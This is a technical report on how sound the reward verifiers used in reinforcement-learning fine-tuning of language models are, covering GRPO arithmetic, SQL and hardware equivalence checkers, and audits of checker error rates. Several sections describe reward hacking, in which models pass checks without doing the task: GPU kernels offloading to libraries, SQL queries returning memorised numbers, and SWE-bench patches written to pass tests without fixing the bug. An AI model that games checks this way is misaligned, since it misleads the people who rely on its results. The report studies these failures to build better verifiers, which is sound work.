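# Soundness of reward signals in fine-tuning language models for specialised domains

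## How a reward trains a model, and the two ways it can be wrong

A large language model is a program that writes text a small piece at a time, drawing each piece from a probability distribution that depends on all the text before it. It is first trained on a large, general body of text. Fine-tuning is further training that fits the model to a narrower job. In supervised fine-tuning, people collect good answers and train the model to imitate them. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or a person gives each one a score, called the reward, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. If the reward favours bad answers, training makes those more likely.

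In this report, a specialised domain is one where good examples are scarce, only an expert can judge an answer, and the work has its own notation and tools. Formal proof, chemical synthesis, medical treatment and file-access rules all fit. The scarcity of examples makes it hard to train a model by imitation, but the tools partly make up for this, because a program that checks experts' work can also check a model's. Jha, Jana and colleagues (2024), in *RLSF*, used such checks to fine-tune small models on five tasks, including translating plain-language pseudo-code into C++ and finding the ingredients that would make a given molecule. For the C++ task, the reward came from a compiler and a set of tests. Functional correctness for Google's CodeGemma-2b model rose by 31.43% over supervised fine-tuning.

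Expert judgement is harder to replace. In the guide to its reinforcement fine-tuning service, which it is now winding down, OpenAI says that expert graders must agree on the ideal output. Where they disagree, no scoring program can be right, because there is no settled answer to match.

### The training loop

In each round of training, the model samples several outputs for a prompt, and a verifier scores them. The verifier is the program or model that assigns rewards. An update then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it, to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more probable and outputs like the low-scoring ones less probable. The next round samples from the updated model, so each update affects which outputs the verifier scores next.

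OpenAI's guide uses the example of a model that answers questions about a fictional company's security from an internal policy document. When asked whether the company has a dedicated security team, the model must return "yes", "no" or "needs review", with a short explanation. Half the reward comes from an exact match on the verdict. The other half comes from a second language model, which scores the explanation between 0 and 1. An answer with the right verdict and an explanation scored 0.5 therefore earns 0.75.

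Many systems use a plainer reward, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, from an automatic check such as comparing a final answer with a key or running a program against tests. This is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, a name that Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, trace to the Tülu 3 training recipe. The usual companion is an update rule called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. GRPO scores each output against the others sampled for the same prompt. Write μ for the mean of the group's rewards and σ for their standard deviation. Output i, with reward rᵢ, then has the advantage

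$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

A positive advantage raises the probability of that output and a negative one lowers it. The larger the advantage in either direction, the larger the change. To keep the steps small, the rule clips large changes in probability, and a penalty grows as the model drifts from a fixed reference copy.

### What one wrong verdict does

Suppose a prompt has eight sampled outputs, two of them correct. An output is correct if it does what the task's author intended, whatever the verifier returns. If the verifier makes no errors, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation (dividing by eight, not seven) is 0.433, so each correct output gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The table adds two cases, each with a single verifier error.

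| Verdicts on the eight outputs | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage of accepted outputs | Advantage of rejected outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0.250 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| One correct output rejected | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| One wrong output accepted | 0.375 | 0.484 | +1.29 | −0.77 |

The middle row shows a false rejection, where the verifier marks a correct output wrong. The push on that output drops from +1.73 to −0.38, the same as for each of the six wrong outputs, while the push on the other correct output rises from +1.73 to +2.65. The total push towards the two correct outputs shrinks by about a third, from 3.46 to 2.27. It is still in the right direction, but training now favours only the correct output that the verifier accepts. Gupta and Joshi give the example of "1/2" and "0.5", which are equal, although a checker that compares strings may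 accept only one of them. A model trained on that checker's rewards learns some mathematics and also learns to write fractions in the checker's format.

A false acceptance is a wrong output that the verifier marks correct. In the last row it gets +1.29, the same as each correct output, so the update does not distinguish between them. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) describes the model in this case as "rewarded for being wrong", in contrast to the case where it is penalised for behaviour that deserves a reward.

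Verifier errors do more harm on hard prompts, which are common in specialised domains. If all eight outputs are wrong and the verifier accepts one, that output gets an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight under a pass-or-fail reward, and the model is pushed strongly towards a wrong output. If exactly one output is correct and the verifier rejects it, all eight rewards and advantages are zero, and the model learns nothing from a rare success. Some variants of GRPO don't divide by the standard deviation, which reduces the advantage of a lone accepted output from +2.65 to +0.875, but an accepted wrong output still gets the same advantage as an accepted correct one.

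A verifier that crashes on an output makes neither error, because it returns no verdict. The audit in *Where the Verifier Fails* counts crashes separately from rejections, so that a verifier gets no credit for crashing on an incorrect output.

### Two senses of "sound"

Writers on rewards often call a verifier "sound" to mean it is trustworthy. In logic, the word has an exact meaning, which allows two opposite guarantees.

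*From Soundiness to Soundness*, a set of lecture slides on program analysis by Smaragdakis, defines soundness as "analysis claim implies truth", much as a sound logic proves only true theorems. The hard part is deciding what the claim is. A data race detector looks for bugs in which two parts of a program touch the same memory at once. Its claim is that the program has a race, so it is sound if every race it reports is real, even if it misses others. A type checker's claim is that the program is free of type errors, so it is sound if no program it passes has one, even if it rejects some good programs.

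A verifier in a training loop accepts outputs as correct or rejects them as wrong. It has *sound rejections* if it never rejects a correct output, and *sound acceptances* if it never accepts a wrong one. A verifier can have either property without the other.

The theory behind the first sense comes from bug finding. *Mizzle* (2026) credits Peter O'Hearn's incorrectness logic, from 2020, with the observation that justifies tools that report only real bugs. Suppose a program can end with x equal to 1 or 2. In Hoare logic, the classical logic for proving programs correct, a valid description may include outcomes that never happen, so "x ends as 1, 2 or 3" is valid because no run falls outside it. Incorrectness logic instead lets a description omit outcomes that do happen, so "x ends as 1" is valid because some run ends there. If x = 3 would be a bug, an alarm based on the Hoare description would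 be false. Incorrectness logic rules out that alarm, but a bug at x = 2 may go unreported. *Outcome Logic* (2023) describes Hoare logic as having no false negatives and incorrectness logic as having no false positives, where a "positive" is a reported bug.

The classic source for the second sense is the theory of interactive proofs, in which a powerful prover tries to convince a sceptical verifier over several rounds of challenge. *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) states the theory's two guarantees. Soundness means that the verifier accepts a false claim with probability at most q^T, where T is the number of rounds and q, below 1, is the chance that a false claim survives one round. If q is one half, ten rounds bring the risk under one in a thousand. Completeness means that the verifier accepts a true claim, honestly defended, with probability at least 1 − p^T, for some p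 below 1. The paper adds that neither guarantee carries over when language models play both parts, because a model acting as verifier can miss a flawed argument or reject a good one.

Current work on language models uses both senses, and two papers from 2026 use "soundness error" for opposite mistakes. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls a generated test sound if a known correct program passes it, so a soundness error is a false rejection, in which a test fails correct code. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) studies models that check reasoning step by step, and there the term means accepting a wrong step, which is a false acceptance.

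"Positive" and "negative" flip in the same way, depending on whether the thing detected is a correct output or a bug:

| Usage | False rejection | False acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| RLVR, as in Gupta and Joshi | false negative | false positive |
| Bug finding | false positive, false alarm | false negative, missed bug |
| Test generation, as in Xu and colleagues | soundness error | test too weak to expose the bug |
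| Reasoning verifiers, as in Balcan and colleagues | completeness error | soundness error |

Meyer's *Soundness and Completeness* explains why no convention will settle this. Suppose a tool wrongly concludes that a piece of reachable code can never run. If the tool is a style checker, it has raised a false alarm, which makes it incomplete. If it is part of a compiler that deletes dead code, it will delete code the program needs, which makes it unsound. Both tools make the same mistake, but they differ in which case counts as desirable. Meyer advises dropping "true positive" and related terms from program analysis and naming the cases directly.

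Which error is worse also depends on how the verdict is used. Balcan and colleagues argue that false acceptance is worse when a verifier guides a model during use, because the system builds on the bad step, whereas after a false rejection it can ask for another try. The point about false rejection is weaker in training, because although the loop samples again, it has already made the rejected correct output less likely.

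### Guarantees that can be empty

A verifier can avoid one kind of error completely and still be useless. If it accepts everything, it never rejects a correct output, so its rejections are perfectly sound. If it rejects everything, its acceptances are perfectly sound because it makes none. Meyer illustrates this with a bank that could stop all card fraud by refusing every transaction.

Under GRPO, a verifier that accepts every output has the same effect as one that rejects every output. All outputs in a group get the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from comparing them. The statistic J, the share of correct outputs accepted minus the share of wrong outputs accepted, is zero for both verifiers. Soundness can also guarantee very little for a less extreme verifier. If a blank page is never the right answer, a verifier that rejects only blank pages has sound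 rejections, but a model trained against it learns only to write something.

Xu and colleagues give a formula in which the emptiness is visible. They choose among N candidate programs by running K generated tests on each and keeping the program that passes the most. Let α be the probability that a test fails the known correct program. Let δ be the probability that a test passes the correct program and catches a given wrong one, taken for whichever wrong candidate is hardest to catch. If the tests are independent, at least one candidate is correct, and δ is larger than α, the chance of picking a wrong program is at most

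$$(N-1)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{K(\delta-\alpha)^2}{2}\right)$$

With 16 candidates, a margin δ − α of 0.5 and 64 tests, that comes to about half a percent. Perfectly sound tests have α = 0, but if they are so easy that some wrong program passes them all, δ is also 0. The margin is then 0, and running more tests doesn't help. Xu and colleagues found that a reward for soundness alone can encourage such trivial tests, so they train the test writer in two stages. The first stage rewards any new test that the correct program passes. The second rewards only tests that the correct program passes and a program known to be wrong fails.

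Even their soundness check shows only that one correct program passes, so it doesn't guarantee that every rejection is sound. When a task has several valid answers, a test that requires the reference program's exact output can still reject another correct program.

A learned verifier that must never accept a wrong step has to reject every step not yet established as correct, so it may reject correct steps too. Balcan and colleagues prove that, for some classes of verifier, allowing one more false acceptance can prevent an arbitrarily large number of these false rejections.

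### Exact rewards, heuristic rewards and reward hacking

An exact reward has both guarantees because it accepts all correct outputs and no others. A heuristic reward, such as a language model's grade for an essay, correlates with correctness, but neither its acceptances nor its rejections are guaranteed to be right. Other rewards have only one of the two guarantees. Much of the literature, including *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), makes a coarser distinction between the ground-truth reward, which defines the objective, and the proxy that training uses in its place. Those terms don't separate rewards with one guarantee from rewards with none, since every reward that isn't exact is called a proxy.

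A checker is exact only if it matches what the task's author wanted, and even a carefully built one can fail to do so. In the C++ experiments of Jha and colleagues, a correct program is one that does what the pseudo-code asks. No algorithm can decide that in general, so they count a program as functionally correct if it passes all the tests for its problem. The tests serve as the specification, the formal statement of the task that the verifier checks. A program can pass them and still fail on an input they leave out. Their paper calls compiler feedback "sound", which is fair for the claim that a line does not compile, but not for the claim that a passing program works.

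For most rewards, nobody knows how large the gap is between the reward and the true objective. Arunkumar V and Gandhudi (2026) point out in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* that when this gap goes unmeasured for a rubric, judge or hand-written checker, a rising reward looks the same whether the model is improving or exploiting the checker. Exploiting the checker is called reward hacking, where training raises the measured reward while performance on the intended task falls or stalls.

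Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, here the model with its current weights. Write V₁(π) and V₂(π) for the average return that policy π earns under two reward functions. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are policies π and π′ with

$$V_1(\pi) < V_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad V_2(\pi) > V_2(\pi')$$

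so that moving from π to π′ is an improvement by one reward and a loss by the other. Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth 1 point when clean. If the proxy pays only for the attic, cleaning the attic alone beats cleaning the other two rooms by 1 to 0, while the true score is 1 against 2. That proxy is hackable. If the proxy pays for the attic and the bedroom and ignores only the kitchen, no such pair of plans exists.

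The good outcome in the robot example depends on the robot having only eight fixed plans to choose from. Skalse and colleagues prove that when a policy can mix its actions in any proportions, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. The verifier that accepts everything gives a constant reward, so it is unhackable, because training cannot exploit a reward that it cannot raise.

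The 2022 definition is strict, since one bad pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable, even if no training run would ever reach it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines hackability relative to a base policy. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour, and it is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy. In the paper's traffic example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes as people normally drive, but a policy trained to maximise it does worse on the true reward than typical human driving. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates this test as a single inequality and describes it as less strict than the 2022 definition. In fine-tuning, the test is whether the trained model is worse at the real task than the model it started from.

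Neither formal definition covers a stall, in which the proxy score rises while the true score stays the same. The robot whose proxy ignores the kitchen can switch from cleaning the kitchen to cleaning the bedroom, which raises its proxy score from 0 to 1 and leaves its true score at 1. Skalse and colleagues class that proxy as unhackable. The working definition above includes stalls because someone paying for a training run would still want to know that the proxy score had risen without any improvement in the true score.

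Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, apply the 2022 definition to pass-or-fail verifiers. The proxy return is the probability that the verifier accepts an output, and the true return is the probability that the output is correct. They assume that the verifier never rejects a correct output, so the only possible errors are false acceptances, which they call hacks. Even then, training can raise the probability of acceptance while the probability of correctness falls.

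## Which guarantee each kind of check can give

A verifier tests whether an output has some property, and its guarantee depends on how that property relates to correctness. If every correct output has the property, the property is necessary for correctness, and rejecting outputs that lack it is sound. If only correct outputs have the property, it is sufficient for correctness, and accepting outputs that have it is sound.

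Database queries allow almost every kind of check. In a text-to-SQL task, the model reads a question in plain language and writes a query in SQL, the standard database language. The training data pair each question with a reference query. *Single-Database Rewards Are Hackable* (Rai, Singh and Aggarwal, 2026) describes a model that was asked how many distinct customers had bought a grocery product in 2025, but wrote a query that counted distinct orders. In the database available to the model, each buyer had placed one order, so both counts were 10. On a copy where two customers had placed five orders between them, the reference query returned 12 and the model's returned 15.

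### Necessary conditions

A correct query has to run, so a verifier can safely reject one that crashes. This check rules out very little, and the order-counting query passes it. A stronger check compares the query's result with the reference query's result on one database. If the reference is right, and a correct query is one that returns the same result as the reference on every possible database, then a mismatch on this database proves the query wrong. A match doesn't show that the two queries would agree on other databases. Tests of ordinary programs work the same way if they are valid, meaning that every correct program passes them.

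Passing a check can be necessary for a correct solution in one task but not in another. In a compiled language, a program with a type error cannot run, so rejecting it is sound, but type checking is optional in Python, and a program that fails it can still work. Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) report a similar problem in *iCoder-27B*, where they trained a model to write GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. Some outputs passed the numerical check by handing the computation back to an existing software library, so they began rejecting any output that did this. One benchmark allowed solutions to replace only part of the library's code, and there the new check rejected valid, faster solutions. The final version applies the check only to tasks that forbid handing computation back to the library.

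Result matching has a similar limit. If a question asks for any two papers by an author, many results are right, but comparison with one stored result rejects most of them. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (Zhu and Choi, 2026) handles such questions by having the reference return all the papers and checking that the model's result is a subset of the right size.

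### Sufficient conditions

The strongest check on a query is a proof that it returns the same result as the reference on every database. *A Symbolic Approach to Proving Query Equivalence Under Bag Semantics* (2020) presents SPES, a prover that never proves two queries equivalent when they are not, but cannot prove every equivalence. *Bound to be Complete* (2026) explains that SQL equivalence is undecidable, so no verifier can guarantee both sound acceptances and sound rejections for the whole language. The paper calls a verifier with the first guarantee "sound" and one with the second "complete". Both guarantees are possible for restricted kinds of query. For example, SPES is also complete for simple queries that filter and join tables, as long as its solver can decide all their conditions.

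Some tools that look like provers check only a necessary condition for equivalence. VeriEQL (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) turns two queries into a logical formula and searches for a database, with at most N rows per table, on which their results differ. If it finds one, the queries are different. If it finds none, they agree on every database within that limit but could still differ on a larger one. For example, a query for customers with at least three orders and a query for customers with at least four both return nothing when the orders table has at most two rows, so they pass the check with a limit of two rows. But that limit is enough to catch the query that counts orders instead of customers, because one customer with two grocery orders gives 1 for customers and 2 for orders.

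Hardware design has the same range of checks. *VeriInteresting* (2026) contrasts simulation, which tests a circuit on a limited set of inputs, with formal equivalence checking, which covers all input states but takes more computation and needs a trusted reference design. Since a digital circuit has finitely many states, an equivalence checker with unlimited time would always correctly determine whether a design matches the reference.

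A wrong reference breaks both guarantees. In a widely used training set, the reference query for a question about tweets with over 1,000 likes selected tweets with more than 10. A verifier that proves equivalence to that query accepts the same mistake and rejects the right answer. Such errors are common, as Zhu and Choi's experts corrected the reference query in 52.1% of the training examples they sampled. A reference can also be faithful to a badly stated task, a problem covered in the section on formal checkers.

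### Matching text, and scores that guarantee neither

Matching a query's text to the reference text is a sufficient condition for correctness, since a copy of a correct query is correct. But it rejects every correct query that is worded differently, and most SQL questions have many. Matching a final answer is less strict, but it needs a parser that finds the answer and recognises equivalent forms, and a bug in the parser can cause false acceptances or false rejections. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit which found that a mathematics checker accepted answers off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more. If the task's author also wants valid reasoning, accepting a correct answer reached by a faulty argument is also a false acceptance.

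Similarity scores give credit for partial matches to a reference, so they lose the guarantee that a full match provides. *Reward Blindness* (Nair, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a database that stores gender as "F". A query that filters on "Female" may share nearly all its text with the reference and still return the wrong count, while a correct query with a different structure may share much less. Learned reward models and language-model judges have the same weakness, because their training does not ensure that high-scoring answers are correct or that correct answers score highly.

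Checks from the same kind of source can give different guarantees. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) sorts rewards into those that come from tools, comparison with a reference, and learned evaluators. A compiler and a theorem prover are both tools, but passing the compiler is necessary and not sufficient for correctness, while a completed proof is sufficient for meeting the specification.

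The table shows each check applied to two answers to the grocery question: the order-counting query and a correct query worded differently from the reference.

| Check | Order-counting query (wrong) | Reworded query (correct) | Guarantee | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs without error | accepts | accepts | sound rejections | the engine supports the syntax; no time limit |
| Same result on one database | accepts | accepts | sound rejections | right reference; only one right result |
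| Same result on several databases | rejects if one has a repeat buyer | accepts | sound rejections | as above; each database could really occur |
| No counterexample up to N rows per table | rejects if N is 2 or more | accepts | sound rejections | as above; the tool models SQL correctly |
| Proof of equivalence | rejects | accepts if it finds a proof | sound acceptances | right reference; bug-free prover |
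| Same text as the reference | rejects | rejects | sound acceptances | right reference |
| Similarity score or model judge | either | either | neither | none that would give a guarantee |

### Combining checks

Suppose a verifier accepts an output only if it passes several necessary conditions. A correct output passes them all, so rejections stay sound, and each extra condition can only remove false acceptances. Rai and colleagues built their reward this way. Besides the original database, they run each query on a few hidden copies (usually two), which a program generates by editing the data that the question reads. With Cₖ equal to 1 if the results match on database k and 0 otherwise, the reward is

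$$R = C_0 \times C_1 \times \cdots \times C_K$$

They tested the verifier on 2,847 correct queries, 1,814 queries with realistic bugs and 2,839 deliberate cheats, such as a query that returns a memorised number. Using only the original database, the verifier accepted 29.5% of the buggy queries and 54.1% of the cheats. Adding the copies cut those figures to 16.8% and 1.9%, and raised J on the cheats from 0.46 to 0.98. The verifier rejected no correct query with or without the copies. An equivalent query matches the reference on every database, so the lack of false rejections mainly confirms that the implementation works.

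The added checks have to differ from the old one. A single database, as large as the original and two copies combined, accepted only 7.8% of the buggy queries, fewer than the copies did, but it accepted every memorised number. A reward that makes fewer errors in an audit may also not change training much. Rai and colleagues trained a small model with a softer version of the reward, based on the share of copies matched, and it did no better on their own test questions than a model trained on the original database alone. The two rewards disagreed on only about 5–7% of the models' outputs.

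The rule is reversed for sufficient conditions, such as a completed proof. A verifier that accepts an output when any one of several provers succeeds still accepts only correct outputs, and each extra prover can only reduce false rejections. Mixing the two kinds of condition preserves at most one of the guarantees. Requiring both a passed test and a completed proof keeps acceptances sound, because the proof alone ensures that, but it rejects correct outputs that have no proof. Requiring a language-model judge's approval on top of valid tests removes the tests' guarantee that correct programs are accepted, since the judge may reject one.

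Adding up the scores from several checks is different from requiring an answer to pass all of them. *ReEx-SQL* (2025) describes a reward that gives one point for a query that runs, another for a matching result, and up to one more for the share of the reference's tables, columns and other entities that the query mentions. If these terms have equal weight, a query that runs and mentions every entity but returns the wrong result gets 2 points out of 3. A correct query that mentions half of the entities gets 2.5, less than a correct query that mentions more of them. A sum keeps a guarantee only in special cases. Rewarding only the full total is the same as requiring every check, and giving the same reward for any positive total is the same as accepting an answer that passes any one check. The section on partial credit covers what models learn from the totals in between.

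Designers can avoid much of this by computing some scores only after others. *ChipSeek* (2025) trains a model to write hardware designs and checks format, syntax, whether the design can become a physical circuit, and function, running each check only if the previous one passes. Masud and colleagues describe a similar method for code, where a score for reasoning quality counts only if the program passes its tests, so it can rank passing programs but can't make up for a failed test. However, a correct answer can still fail one of the earlier checks. ChipSeek's format check requires reasoning and answer to be in marked sections, so a working circuit without the marks fails.

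### When the checker has no answer

A verifier that checks both a necessary and a sufficient condition can return three verdicts. It accepts an output if the sufficient condition holds, rejects it if the necessary one fails, and otherwise returns "unknown". Time limits and unsupported features also produce unknowns. He et al. tested VeriEQL on 24,455 pairs of queries and settled 77% of them, leaving more than 5,000 unknown.

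Training also needs a reward for outputs the check leaves undecided, and the choice can determine which guarantee holds. If every definite verdict is right, scoring undecided outputs 0 keeps acceptances sound but falsely rejects the correct ones, while scoring them 1 keeps rejections sound but falsely accepts the wrong ones.

Zhu and Choi give a query no reward if its result differs from the reference result. If the results match, the reward is 1 when VeriEQL finds the queries equivalent or returns no verdict, and 1 − β when it finds a counterexample. They justify giving 1 − β instead of zero by citing VeriEQL's timeouts and unsupported features, but those cases already receive the full reward. A better reason would be that some counterexamples are misleading, such as a database that the formal rules allow but the business would never have. However, queries with real errors also keep part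 of their reward. The choice affects many outputs, because on average VeriEQL refuted 32.8% of the queries that result matching had accepted.

Scoring unknowns as 0 can also penalise correct answers. In *Reward-Weighted On-Policy Distillation*, Zou, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to write assertions, which are formal statements of how a circuit must behave over time. Their free equivalence checker does not support assertions that something must eventually happen. When they compared each of 79 reference assertions with itself, the checker returned no verdict on 12, so scoring unknowns as 0 would have marked those 12 reference answers wrong. One of their training methods drops outputs that get no verdict. Another gives them 0.15 if their syntax is valid, compared with 0 for an assertion the checker rejects outright, 0.4 for one that implies the reference but is not equivalent to it,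 0.6 for one that only follows from the reference, and 1 for a proven match.

The free checker's acceptances were more reliable than its rejections. A commercial tool confirmed all 144 outputs that the free checker had judged fully equivalent. If those outputs are typical, less than about 2% of such acceptances are false, at 95% confidence. However, the commercial tool also accepted some outputs that the free checker had explicitly rejected.

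Sometimes a check returns no verdict for reasons unrelated to the model's output. In the hardware half of their project, Yang and colleagues found one test program that tried to open a missing file before it reached the model's design. Scoring such errors as 0 penalises a whole family of tasks and makes a broken server look like a weak model. They also found that the system had wrongly counted some test programs as passes when they stopped early without reporting a failure. The revised reward is 1 for an explicit pass and 0 for a judged failure. Outputs that still have no verdict after a retry get −1, and the update excludes them.

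Leaving them out is not the same as giving them a neutral score. Take eight outputs, of which the verifier accepts two, rejects four and fails to judge two. The advantages under GRPO, calculated as in the earlier example, are:

| Treatment of the two unjudged outputs | Accepted | Rejected | Unjudged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Score 1 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +1.00 |
| Score −1, as an ordinary reward | +1.41 | 0 | −1.41 |
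| Fill in the mean of the other six | +1.63 | −0.82 | 0 |
| Leave out of the calculation | +1.41 | −0.71 | 0 |

Filling in the mean shrinks the standard deviation, which inflates the push on the other six outputs, so Yang and colleagues rejected it. Leaving outputs out also has a weakness. A timeout can come from an overloaded machine or from a design that never finishes running, and if timeouts carry no penalty, a model does better with an output that times out than with one that fails. Yang and colleagues limit this by retrying only failures on a fixed list of system errors and attributing all other failures to the output.

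Better checking methods can also reduce the number of unknowns. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks whether compiler optimisations preserve a program's behaviour. A language model searches for a proof while another search looks for a counterexample, and Lean, a proof-checking program, must confirm whichever arrives first. The system settled 147 of 148 cases, including ten valid optimisations on which Alive2, the standard automatic checker, had timed out. It was not built to supply training rewards, but a reward that scored Alive2's timeouts as 0 would have rejected all ten.

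### An early attempt to replace learned rewards

In 2024, Jha and colleagues proposed reinforcement learning via symbolic feedback, an early effort to use such checks in place of learned reward models. They argued that learned models are costly to build, guarantee nothing about correctness and usually return one number for a whole answer. In their method, a compiler, solver or algebra system examines each output and returns a certificate, such as a list of errors with their locations. A reward function converts the certificate into a separate reward for each token, the small piece of text that the model writes at each step. Proximal policy optimization, a widely used update rule that predates GRPO, then adjusts the model.

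For C++ programs, tokens on a line with a compiler error get a reward of 0 and all others get 1 + r, where r is the share of tests passed (r is 0 if the program doesn't compile). A program that compiles but fails every test therefore gets 1 on every token, and one that passes half the tests gets 1.5. A correct program must both compile and pass the tests, but adding a separate reward for each condition also rewards incorrect programs.

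A correct program must compile, but experiments by Jha and colleagues show that compiling can be too weak a condition to reward on its own. When the reward was only whether the program compiled, the share of programs from StabilityAI's stable-code-instruct-3b that compiled rose from 12.04% to 48.43%, but the share that passed all tests on the first attempt fell slightly, from 9.96% to 9.22%. The full token-level reward, which also included test results, raised the pass rate to 16.09%. Jha and colleagues credit the token-level detail, but the comparison doesn't separate its effect from that of the test results.

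The chemistry tasks allow a cleaner comparison, because the simple pass-or-fail reward there used the same checks. When the task is to predict a reaction's product, the reward penalises any prediction with atoms that the starting materials lack. Requiring strict conservation of atoms would catch more errors, but it would also reject recorded answers, because the recorded reactions omit by-products. With the weaker rule, token-level feedback raised exact matches for Mistral-7B from 10.4% to 21.3%. The checks were still far from sufficient, since only about a fifth of the predicted products matched the recorded answer, although 98.3% were chemically valid.

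So the method no longer used a learned grader, but it still produced false acceptances. Later work in the same line uses stronger checks. *AIProver* (2026) trains a model to translate mathematical research into Lean, and its reward uses Lean's proof checker and a test of whether two formal statements are equivalent.

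## How often verifiers in use are wrong

To audit a verifier, researchers label a fixed set of outputs as correct or wrong by a method they trust, then count how often the verifier's verdicts differ from those labels. This gives two error rates, the share of correct outputs that the verifier rejects and the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. J is 1 minus the sum of these rates.

Many audits report recall and precision instead. Recall is the share of correct outputs that the verifier accepts, so a recall of 0.9 means it rejects 10% of correct outputs. Precision is the share of accepted outputs that are correct, and it depends on how often the model is right as well as on the verifier. Gupta and Joshi cite a language-model judge that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Those rates imply that about 9% of the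 answers the judge accepts are wrong if the model gets 80% of such problems right, and about 62% if it gets only 20% right. A model that starts out weak in a specialised domain is closer to the second case.

### Answer checkers

Rule-based answer checkers rarely accept a wrong answer, but they often reject a correct one. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three popular checkers on questions from four mathematics training sets, using GPT-4o to decide whether each answer matched the reference. On 1,000 examples, GPT-4o's labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators. For answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open reasoning model, every checker had a precision of at least 0.99. Each checker's average recall was between 0.86 and 0.93, so they rejected 7% to 14% of correct answers. One rejected answer gave an angle as 45° where the reference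 had π/4. Because GPT-4o also judged answers against the reference, these figures don't include errors in the reference answers.

*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger audit, in which two language models rejudged 226,000 answers that a common checker had rejected. Both models called 87,000 of them (38.5%) correct, and a manual review of 200 of those found one mistake. The audit left out the answers the checker had accepted, so 38.5% is not the share of correct answers it rejects. The full set was about a million answers, four for each of more than 250,000 problems. Even if all the answers outside the audit were correct and accepted, the checker rejected about 10% of correct answers, which is close to what Huang and colleagues found. The most common cause of these wrongful rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and then notation,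 such as an interval written as an inequality.

Both audits relied on a model to label the answers. *Where the Verifier Fails* avoids this by rewriting 4,990 reference answers in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a full stop, so any rejected rewrite is a false rejection. Four checker configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites, counting only the forms that each is meant to handle. Two configurations of the same library disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites. Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of one configuration's failures, which should be easy to fix. These rates don't predict how often false rejections would occur in a training run, because models don't write in every form equally often.

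One of the four configurations rejected none of the rewrites it judged, but it returned no verdict on 12.7% of all rewrites. It is also the one that accepts large answers that are off by one, because its numeric rule allows a relative error of one in ten thousand. For example, it treats 10,001 as equal to 10,000, but not 1,001 as equal to 1,000. It accepted 16.0% of the 1,287 off-by-one answers in the audit, but the rate would be close to 100% on a task where most answers are city populations.

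### Unit tests

Unit tests fail mainly by accepting wrong programs. MBPP, a set of small Python tasks, has about three tests per task, and an extended version adds about 105 more to each. Gupta and Joshi report that the original tests accept 15.30% of base-model samples that the extended tests reject.

Programs that fail extended tests are not always wrong. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) audited 2,821 programs that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones during a small model's training. Only 47.57% had confirmed bugs (95% interval 36.4% to 60.5%). With two other models, the figures were 45.37% and 62.78%. Counting every program that fails only the extended tests as a false acceptance would therefore roughly double the apparent number of false acceptances.

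SWE-bench Verified uses larger tasks, in which a model must fix a reported problem in a real software project and pass the project's tests. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked models to write patches that pass the tests without solving the problem, then compared the behaviour of each passing patch with that of the reference fix. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a passing patch that behaved differently from the reference on 11 of 49 tasks (22.4%). On three more tasks, its only passing patches were correct fixes, so the figure would have been 28.6% without the comparison. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote a passing patch that behaved differently on 57.8% of tasks, averaged over three runs.

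These attackers were given part of the reference fix, which a model in training would not have. Without that excerpt, Sonnet 5.5's figure dropped to 32.0%. A patch that behaves differently from the reference fix may also be a valid alternative. On cases that the problem report describes, Sonnet 4 found a difference in 8.2% of tasks and Sonnet 5.5, with the reference excerpt, in 21.8%.

A task counts as hackable if it accepts even one bad patch, so these figures don't show how often verifiers wrongly accept ordinary outputs. To estimate that rate, Rajan examined 873 patches from the training data of an open coding model, all of which had passed their tests but differed in their text from the reference fix. Two model reviewers, whose labels no person checked, agreed that 6.4% of the patches were wrong, and 10.5% were flagged by at least one reviewer.

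Tests can also reject correct programs. Rajan had a model write extra tests to block the bad patches, and 65 of the 105 tests that gave a pass-or-fail result (61.9%) rejected the reference fix. Some had a wrong import path, and one asserted the opposite of what the documentation said. Rajan also cites an OpenAI audit of 138 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks, which found that the benchmark's own tests reject correct solutions in at least 59.4% of them.

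### Model judges and reward models

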